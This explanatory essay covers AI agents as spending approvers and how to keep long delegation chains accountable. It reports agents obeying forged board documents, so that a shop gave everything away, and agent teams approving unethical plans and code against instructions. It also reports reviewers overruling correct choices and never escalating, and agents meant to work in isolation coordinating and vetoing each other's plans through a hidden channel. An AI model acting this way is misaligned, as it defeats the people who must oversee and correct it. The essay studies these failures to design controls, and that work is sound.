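In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tried both versions of the shop, and To Vima republished Joanna Stern's account. Claudius ran the first version alone, using the older model. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order, according to *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* from PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry. When one journalist made up a company rule that it had to stop charging, Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, which costs several times $80, so the limit either had exceptions or didn't work.

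After a week, Anthropic brought in a newer model and Seymour. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, gave it forged documents. According to one, the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. Another was a fake set of notes from a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's approval powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the decision after they discussed it, and everything was free again.

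Seymour had learned about the limits of its authority from the AI agent it was supposed to control. If the data team told a department head that the board had abolished his approval powers, he would probably phone someone to check. Adding a third or fourth AI approver wouldn't have helped if each had relied on the same forged notes. The approvers needed a way to ask the board directly, or at least a list of people who could change their instructions.

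Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. AI approvers that work in one continuous conversation for weeks share this weakness. A company could start a new conversation for each request, but the approver's context would then no longer include what it had refused the day before.

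Anthropic intended the trial as a harsh test to find out what would fail. Nearly 70 journalists could argue with Claudius, and the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude that customers use. Most requesters don't forge board minutes, so the trial is better evidence of how an AI approver copes with deliberate deception than of how it would handle an ordinary padded request. The model and the management changed in the same week, so it is also unclear how much of the temporary improvement came from having a chief executive.

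### Teams compared with single models

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled experiment that compared teams of AI agents with single models on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. For the Claude models, it measured ethical behaviour mainly by how well the work followed the constitution that Anthropic publishes for them. Such a constitution is a behaviour specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave.

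In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and communicated by email. The researchers based the tasks on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. A group of AI models graded the proposals.

The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home. A project manager agent divided up the work, and each coding agent had to get another coding agent's approval for its part. The researchers scored these programs by running them.

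With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and its figures showed that poor and minority borrowers were the most profitable. A single agent refused to target them and proposed financial education and fairer products. A team proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them loans designed to be refinanced, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

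Across the ten consultancy tasks, the teams scored 2.9 points lower on ethics than single agents did, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was partly due to single agents refusing more often, since a refusal counted as ethical, but it was still 2.3 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters weren't ethics experts.

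### Objections that blocked nothing

Some agents in the consultancy teams objected to unethical plans, but other agents often ignored them, or stopped emailing them and carried on with whoever was willing to help. Agents that stayed involved tended to add warnings to a colleague's bad idea instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues think the agents' helpfulness towards one another weakened the tendency to refuse that kept single agents behaving ethically.

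An approver with a veto is harder to bypass. If the director refuses the data team's request, the team can't leave her off the next email. The consultancy resembled a polyarchy, where a project goes ahead as soon as anyone supports it. Its results are therefore most relevant to companies where an AI reviewer can only advise, or where a requester can take a refused request to another AI approver.

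The software teams were closer to an approval chain, because a reviewer could reject a colleague's work. In one run, an agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised an approach that maximised it, then asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method for its own part of the program, but it approved the work without mentioning the conflict.

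More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. Tests that only check whether the program runs can't show that it recommends the wrong articles. In one run, the team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher for containing it. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. The instructions had set a limit of 5%.

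The paper also lists among its contributions a finding that simple review steps don't close the gap, but it reports no experiment that added such a step, and its conclusion leaves fixes to future research. The software results do show that teams could behave worse than single agents even when every part of the work needed a colleague's approval. Because no team worked without reviews, the results can't show whether the reviews helped a little, did nothing or made things worse.

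### The gap with a newer model

The results changed a lot when the researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how far the teams' average ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below those of single agents.

| Type of task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
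| News recommendations | 0.142 | No significant change |

With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethical behavior between agents working alone and in teams nearly disappeared on two of the three types of task. On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, so the gap stayed about the same. Some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores on two consultancy tasks, and averages can hide such rare failures.

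Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 for safe behaviour as an agent, especially in tasks involving email. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model also received extra training for this, which would help explain why the email-based consultancy improved so much. If so, a developer can reduce the problem through training, without redesigning the team, though perhaps only in situations that resemble the training.

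OpenAI's models showed little or no gap, but for less encouraging reasons. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams often did worse at the business task than a single agent. Shen and colleagues stress in their summary that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents.

They also varied the consultancy's structure, creating 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat. Structure had little effect on the results, and the number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most. This is some evidence against the idea that a hierarchy of AI agents must lose more of its principal's intentions than a flat group. But these hierarchies determined who could email whom, and no agent had to approve a request before it could move up a level.

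### Reviewers that overrule too much

An AI reviewer can also do damage by interfering with good decisions. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), one AI agent reviewed another's choice and could replace it. In one set of tasks, the agents chose from seven portfolios of public projects. They had to pick the one with the greatest public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and served enough people from a protected group.

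Ali gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, 96 proposals that were the best choice and 96 that met the conditions but could be improved.

| What the reviewer did when it could overrule anything | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the best choice with a worse one | 57 of 96 | 39 of 96 |
| Found the best choice when the proposal was only adequate | 49 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

Ali then allowed the reviewer to overrule a proposal only if it could show that the proposal broke one of the conditions and that the reviewer's replacement didn't. Ordinary software checked the evidence. This protected every proposal that was already the best choice, but it also kept the reviewer from improving proposals that were merely adequate. On another 96 proposals that broke a condition, the restriction prevented two successful corrections by Qwen and none by Mistral.

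Which rule is better depends on the proposals. Suppose none breaks a condition and 80% are already the best choice. With Qwen as the reviewer, the restricted rule gains correct decisions on 59.4% of that 80% and loses them on 51% of the other 20%, for a net gain of about 37 correct decisions per hundred proposals. The two rules perform equally well when 46% of such proposals are already best, or 68% with Mistral. A company whose requesters usually ask for the right thing should therefore be careful about letting an AI approver substitute its own figure, just as an ordinary approver can do more harm than good when nearly all requests are good.

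Reviewers didn't avoid changing proposals written by the same model. In a separate set of tasks about choosing policies, each model reviewed its own proposals. Qwen's proposals were right in 8 of 96 cases, and the reviewer made 7 of those wrong while correcting 2 others. Mistral's were right in 4 cases, and the reviewer made all 4 wrong while correcting 6 others.

Ali also let the reviewers keep a proposal, replace it, or escalate it if they couldn't verify which option was better. On 48 policy tasks, Qwen kept every correct proposal but also 19 of the 48 that broke a condition, while Mistral replaced every correct one. Neither model escalated anything in 288 reviews. They had all the information they needed, so they may have had no good reason to. But companies with signing-authority matrices often rely on people to pass a risky request upwards even when it is within their limit, and they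 can't assume that an AI approver will do that just because it can.

Both models are small enough to run on a desktop computer and far weaker than the best current ones. A study of code reviews suggests that stronger models can also be unreliable approvers. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked models to accept or reject finished code without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Some accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while others rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

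Putting several of these reviewers in a row would not fix either problem. If their mistakes were independent, three lenient reviewers would pass 46% to 86% of the wrong code, and three strict ones would pass only 7% to 21% of the correct code.

Reliable outside feedback helped more. In the main experiment, coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on code from earlier ones, and completed 51% of the chains. When they learned after each failed request that their work had not passed hidden tests, and got one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. A spending approver has no such tests to run, so judging requests for money will probably be at least as hard.

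### AI agents with company money

Companies have started to give AI agents more direct access to money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the financial technology company Mercury launched payment cards for them in August 2026. An AI agent with its own card doesn't have to borrow an employee's, which should make it easier for auditors to tell their purchases apart, but having the card doesn't determine who checks those purchases.

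PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can undo decades of financial controls by giving one AI agent access to its email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems. The agent could then request, approve and pay for something under a single identity, with no separation of duties. Assigning these steps to three copies of one model would formally restore the separation, but might not restore much independent judgement.

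Andon Labs has moved from vending machines to whole shops and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes businesses in which a lead AI agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. The lead agent has the same relationship to these agents as Seymour had to Claudius, on a larger scale, but there seem to be no published figures on how often it refuses requests or how many of its approvals turn out badly.

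AI agents have also invented approval rules for themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ali, METR reported that agents meant to work in isolation found a shared communication channel and used it to assign tasks, put work on hold and veto each other's plans. Some risked failing their own tasks to help with joint projects. The vetoes served the group's own plans, so a working approval process among AI agents doesn't necessarily protect the interests of the people who deployed them.

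An AI manager that allocates money has to judge what the whole company needs, and early results were poor. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had single models act as the chief financial officer of a simulated company. Two human experts kept the company alive in every run and scored $152.2 million. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, kept it alive in 80% of runs and scored $78.8 million.

The experts used 94% of their actions to close the books, so they knew how much money the company really had, and 3% to raise funds. They still raised more than twice as much as the AI did, and 75% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 24% of the AI's. An AI approver that doesn't look at the accounts first may judge requests just as badly. However, the study dates from March 2026, newer models may do much better, and no other AI agents in the study were asking for a share of the money.

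### What nobody has measured

No known published experiment has tested three or more AI approvers in a row. Project Vend had one AI manager and one AI requester, with a human behind them for purchases. Ali's experiments had one reviewer for each proposal, and the software teams relied on approval between colleagues. None of them can show whether a second AI approver makes the first less careful, or whether a third catches anything the first two missed.

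There also seems to be no direct comparison of how an AI manager built on the requester's model, an AI manager from another developer, and a human manager decide on the same requests. Project Vend is often the closest evidence, but it tested only the first kind of manager. Apparently no one has published the miss rate of an AI approver that decides on real budgets or computing power, either.

A laboratory version would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write 500 requests for computing power, pad half of them in ways that the attached usage logs reveal, and send all 500 through chains of one, two, three and four AI approvers. Some chains would use copies of the requester's model and others a mixture of models. In half of the chains, researchers would tell each approver that others would also sign. They would then measure how many padded and honest requests got through each chain, and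 whether the approvers opened the logs.

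## What can keep a long approval chain accountable?

Each remedy for agency loss works on only some of its causes. Telling three AI approvers to read more carefully won't help much if they share a blind spot. Replacing one of them with a different model won't help either if the requester can create AI agents that spend money without asking anyone.

### Authority that shrinks on the way down

An AI agent can create other AI agents in seconds and give them money to spend, so a chain can grow much faster than any chain of managers. The simplest safeguard is to require every sub-delegation to be narrower than the authority it came from. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes adding this rule on top of the permission systems companies already use. If an employee lets an AI agent edit proposals but not budgets, no agent further down can edit budgets either.

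Narrower limits don't cap total spending, though. Suppose the data team's AI agent has $100,000 for computing and creates three sub-agents with limits of $90,000 each. Every limit is below the parent's, but together the three could spend $270,000. If each created three more with limits of $80,000, those nine could spend another $720,000.

A second rule solves this. Each sub-agent's limit comes out of its parent's remaining budget, and everything it spends counts against the parent too. The data team's agent might set aside $40,000 for a sub-agent that rents machines, $30,000 for one that buys storage and $20,000 for one that runs tests. The machines agent then gives half of its money to a helper. After a few weeks, the accounts could look like this:

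| AI agent | Limit | Handed on | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | $100,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Machines | $40,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Machines agent's helper | $20,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Storage | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Testing | $20,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The five agents have spent $68,000, and they can't spend more than the remaining $32,000 however many helpers they create. But the parent has only $10,000 free, so if the storage agent needs another $12,000, the parent must refuse or take money back from the testing agent. A shared budget would avoid this, but the storage agent could then leave nothing for testing.

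### Designs for AI agents with budgets

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol for AI agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The protocol uses both rules and by default limits a delegation chain to a depth of five. Software checks each payment against eight conditions, including a limit per payment, a list of permitted recipients, and running totals for the day, week and month. It checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so two payments can't both use the last $10,000.

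The running totals would help with the problem of one hundred small purchases. In the policy that Wang plans to test, an agent may spend up to 100 units at a time and 500 a day. A hundred payments of 90 would each be under the single-payment limit, but the sixth in a day would exceed the daily limit.

A payment that fails any check goes to the human owner. A parent agent can't approve its sub-agent's request, although the human sees which agents are in between. This rules out the arrangement in Project Vend, where one copy of Claude decided on another copy's requests. The human also has a lot to do, because nobody else can authorise a new sub-agent. If every agent created three others, for four levels, the human would have to authorise 120 of them.

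The design has other weak points. It works only if AI agents can't reach the signing software directly. An agent may have several policies at once, and a payment goes through if any of them allows it, so a permissive old policy that somebody forgot to cancel would override a strict new one.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives each chain a "delegation budget" with six ceilings, which limit the depth of delegation, the total damage the agents could do, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of different domains, and the cost of computing. The ceilings can fall but not rise from one agent to the next, and each agent inherits what the chain has already used. If a parent agent has used 60 of its 100 points for potential damage, its sub-agent starts with those 60 points already used.

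Muruaga proves that under these rules, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can't reach anything that its parent couldn't. The software also gave the expected result in all 99 test chains, which had two to eight links. But the proof covers only a single line from parent to child. Three sub-agents that each start at 60 points could each use the remaining 40, unless the software also adds up what they use.

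The same system records what agents have done and can forbid certain combinations of actions. For example, an AI agent that has read a confidential document can't then email an outsider. A finance department could use such a rule to stop an agent from creating a new supplier and then paying it. This is close to the risk PYMNTS considers the biggest for AI agents in finance, that they have too much authority rather than that they make up figures. But the record isn't kept after a session ends, so an agent could create the supplier in one session and pay it in the next.

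None of this ensures that a purchase is sensible. In Muruaga's tests, the rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but about 60% of 510 attempts to do harm directly succeeded. These direct attempts often used a single action that the agent was allowed to take. A padded request for $400,000 from a team with a $500,000 limit is much more like these attempts than like data theft.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes making an AI agent liable for violations by any sub-agent it uses. A chain could take on only tasks that its least reliable member has qualified for, so a trusted agent couldn't lend its approval limit to an untrusted one.

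None of these four papers reports that a company is using its design. Muruaga has working software and results from public benchmarks, but no data from real deployments. Wang has released open-source software with 208 tests of the code, but has not yet reported experiments measuring how many unauthorised payments it blocks. Ibrahim and Li have proofs and speed tests on artificial permission data. Baxi's paper is a formal design.

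### What companies did in 2026

Companies mostly used a much simpler control, the spending cap. According to 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the whole year by April. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each tool. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also restricted their staff's use of AI. *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned* (Levytam, 2026) reports that some Apple engineers' daily limit fell from $300 to $200. Heavier users there can get exceptions, but someone has to approve them.

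Accenture seems to pay $29 per person a month for Claude from a central budget and to require authorisation for anything above that, which is charged to a project's budget. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes this arrangement from a leaked memo. Accenture denies setting a firm limit and says the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach. Charging the project is a form of contract design, one of the four classic controls.

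Payment companies have been more cautious about letting AI agents decide alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, which lets its agents pay merchants if the user approves each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks this safeguard will not last and shouldn't, since an agent that asks about everything is little more than a faster checkout. That criticism is fair for small purchases, but a company loses little convenience by asking a person about every $400,000 contract.

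### Why a cap doesn't improve anyone's judgement

A hard cap limits the damage from bad approvals, but each approval can be just as careless as before. Suppose an approver receives 50 good requests and 50 bad ones, each for $10,000, and approves 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. The company spends $600,000 and wastes $150,000 of it. If the company then caps her total at $300,000, and she approves requests in the order they arrive until the money runs out, it wastes about $75,000, assuming good and bad requests arrive evenly mixed. That is still a quarter of what it spends.

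| | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Money wasted | Share wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 45 | 15 | $150,000 | 25% |
| $300,000 cap | 22.5 | 7.5 | $75,000 | 25% |

On average, the cap halves the waste, but it also halves the useful spending. Her miss rate is still 30%.

A cap can improve the requests themselves. Teams that know money is short may send only their best ideas or pad their requests less. But they may also rush to ask before other teams do, which would make the requests worse.

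Even so, a cap is worth having because it limits losses from failures nobody foresaw. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. With Uber's cap, a company of 10,000 people couldn't spend more than $15 million a month on any one tool, even if every approval was a mistake.

In Wagman's example of what a spending cap misses, someone asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000, and it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The agent had permission to make every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants people to give agents a mandate that also covers priorities and when to check with them, such as before buying anything nonrefundable. The insurance company could do the same by telling its approver to fund new machines only when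 the old ones are busy. No rule yet settles who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but gets the mandate wrong.

It can even be hard to prove what the mandate was. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look. The retailer, the AI company and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. One remedy is a signed record, passed along with the task, that states the task's limits, including whether the agent may pass its purchasing power to another agent. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would generally require such agents to keep records of their actions, but it wouldn't expressly require records that can be linked across companies.

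### Fewer approvers, with something to answer for

If approvers sign without reading because others will sign too, the simplest remedy is to have fewer approvers. The company could keep two for the data team's request and have each check something different. The department head would confirm that the existing machines are busy, and the purchasing officer would confirm that the price is reasonable. If the machines turn out to be idle, everyone knows the department head was responsible for checking.

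In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend clear roles. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. A current AI model generally does whatever its safety training and instructions don't forbid, so each agent in a long chain may pass on a slightly wrong request because nothing in it breaks a rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is still doubtful, and to challenge it or ask a human.

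That may be difficult to achieve, since the small models in Ali's experiments never escalated anything, although newer ones may be better at this.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and get fresh authority from a human. An AI agent normally has no money to pay damages, so in practice the liability would have to fall on the company that runs or supplies it, unless the agent has put up a deposit.

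Naming a responsible person can also create a "moral crumple zone". Tomašev and colleagues warn against this arrangement, in which an organisation puts a human in the chain who has no real control and mainly absorbs the blame. A director who has ten seconds for each request is in this position. The board can see from her name on the form whom to punish, but she has no time to open the usage logs.

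### Audits that skip the middle

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the one below it and send a signed report upwards. The agent at the top then only needs to judge whether its immediate subordinate checks well. This scales well, but a signature proves only who wrote a report. If the director accepts a mistaken summary from the department head, the chief executive receives a signed report that repeats the mistake. To address this, the framework proposes that an independent third party certify the checkers.

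The board could also use a skip-level audit, in which someone working for it picks approved requests at random and examines the original documents without going through the director. Department heads' mistakes reflect on the director, so she has some reason to overlook them that the board's auditor doesn't have.

The audit doesn't have to be large. Suppose a fifth of all requests are bad. An approver who passes 90% of good requests and 30% of bad ones will have about four bad requests in every fifty he approves, while one who signs everything will have about ten. An auditor who examines fifty approvals from each can usually tell them apart. With a sample of ten, the expected numbers are about one and two, which are too close to distinguish the approvers reliably. The approvers shouldn't know in advance which requests the auditor will pick, for the reason Calvo and Wellisz gave.

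An auditor who arrives six months later can see from the usage logs whether the team needed the machines. The audit won't recover the $150,000, but it can change how the next request is handled. To be fair, the auditor should judge the approver on whether they looked at the evidence available at the time. If demand fell because a competitor cut its prices, the approver may have made a good decision that turned out badly.

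Among the designs for AI agents, Baxi's comes closest to this. Agents face random spot audits, and the chance of one rises with the time *t* since the last:

1 − e^(−*μt*)

Agents with more authority have a higher audit rate *μ*. If *μ* is 0.1 per week, the chance of an audit is about 10% one week after the last one and 63% after ten weeks. If an agent fails, it immediately loses any authority that its new results don't support. These audits test the agent on new problems and don't recheck its past decisions, so a company would probably want both kinds of check.

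Good records make a long approval chain easier to keep accountable. Before every action, Muruaga's system records which agent is acting and with what authority. If it can't write the record, it doesn't act. To find out whether an AI approver actually checked a request, the company should also record which attachments the approver opened.

### Reports and rewards

Regular reports of each unit's total spending can reveal a pattern of small purchases. Such reports have become easy to produce for AI spending. Microsoft and Databricks sell "gateway" software that monitors how much AI each employee uses and can enforce a limit.

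But people can also treat a report as a competition. Amazon used to rank its employees by how much AI they used, and dropped the ranking after finding that people were running up large bills to raise their rank. A better report would show how much the data team spent on computing and what share of that computing it used.

The company could also pay a reviewer to refuse wasteful requests. If she gets $1,000 for each wasteful request she refuses and loses nothing for refusing good ones, she earns the most by refusing everything. If she also loses $1,000 for each good request she refuses, she should refuse only those that are more likely wasteful than good. If the penalty is $3,000, she should refuse only when she is at least 75% sure a request is wasteful, because at 75% the expected reward and the expected penalty are both $750.

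The penalty should therefore reflect what a wrong refusal costs the company. To apply it, the auditor has to find out which refused requests were good, and so needs to examine refusals as well as approvals. A developer could build the same payoffs into an AI reviewer's training. A company that rents its model can at least use them to score several models on old requests and choose the best.

### A person among the AI approvers

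Tomašev and colleagues warn of "cognitive monoculture", in which many AI agents depend on a few models and therefore fail together. When approvers are copies of the same model, replacing one with another developer's model helps somewhat, and giving one approver direct access to the usage logs may help more. The company could also have a person approve requests at one level, preferably by reading the original request rather than an AI approver's summary.

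Human review is difficult when there are many cases. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 review requests in half an hour, which leaves the human 36 seconds for each. AESP has no defence against this yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists the concern that oversight can become overloaded faster than humans can intervene.

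Human review is manageable if the requests to be read are chosen carefully. Suppose AI approvers pass 700 requests a month, and a person needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take almost 117 hours. If 40 of the requests are above $50,000, reading only those would take less than seven hours, but the reviewer would miss any mistakes the AI approvers make on smaller requests. Adding a random 5% of the others would bring the total to about 12 hours and give the company a chance of noticing a mistake that the AI approvers keep making.

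The random requests also help human reviewers stay in practice. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who see only the rare, difficult cases lose the skill they need to judge them. They suggest giving humans some ordinary work that AI could have done, even though this is less efficient.

Another recommendation is to deliberately make review harder in uncertain cases, for example by requiring the reviewer to write a justification. If the system does this too often, reviewers get used to it and approve without thinking.

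### Delay and lost work

Muruaga's experiments give a rare measurement of what strict controls cost. Across 949 tests with a Claude model, the rules reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. When the researchers simulated a human who could approve those actions, the loss was 8.6 points. The cost varied a lot by type of work:

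| Type of task | Loss when the system refused | Loss with simulated human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 18.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Slack messages | 16.5 points | 13.0 points |
| Office work | 14.7 points | 9.6 points |
| Travel | 4.0 points | none |

A simulated human is always available to review a payment, but a real one may be asleep or at lunch. In AESP, a review request expires after 30 minutes by default, so a payment that needs approval at three in the morning will probably fail.

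Some companies think spending limits do more harm than good. Databricks sets no cap on its engineers' AI budgets, which makes sense if the engineers use the tools well and a cap would mostly stop useful work.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting small, short and predictable tasks bypass the whole procedure, because checking them could cost more than they are worth. The data team's $400,000 is large enough to justify checking. If an hour reviewing the usage logs costs the company $100 and has even a 1% chance of removing the $150,000 of padding, it saves $1,500 on average.
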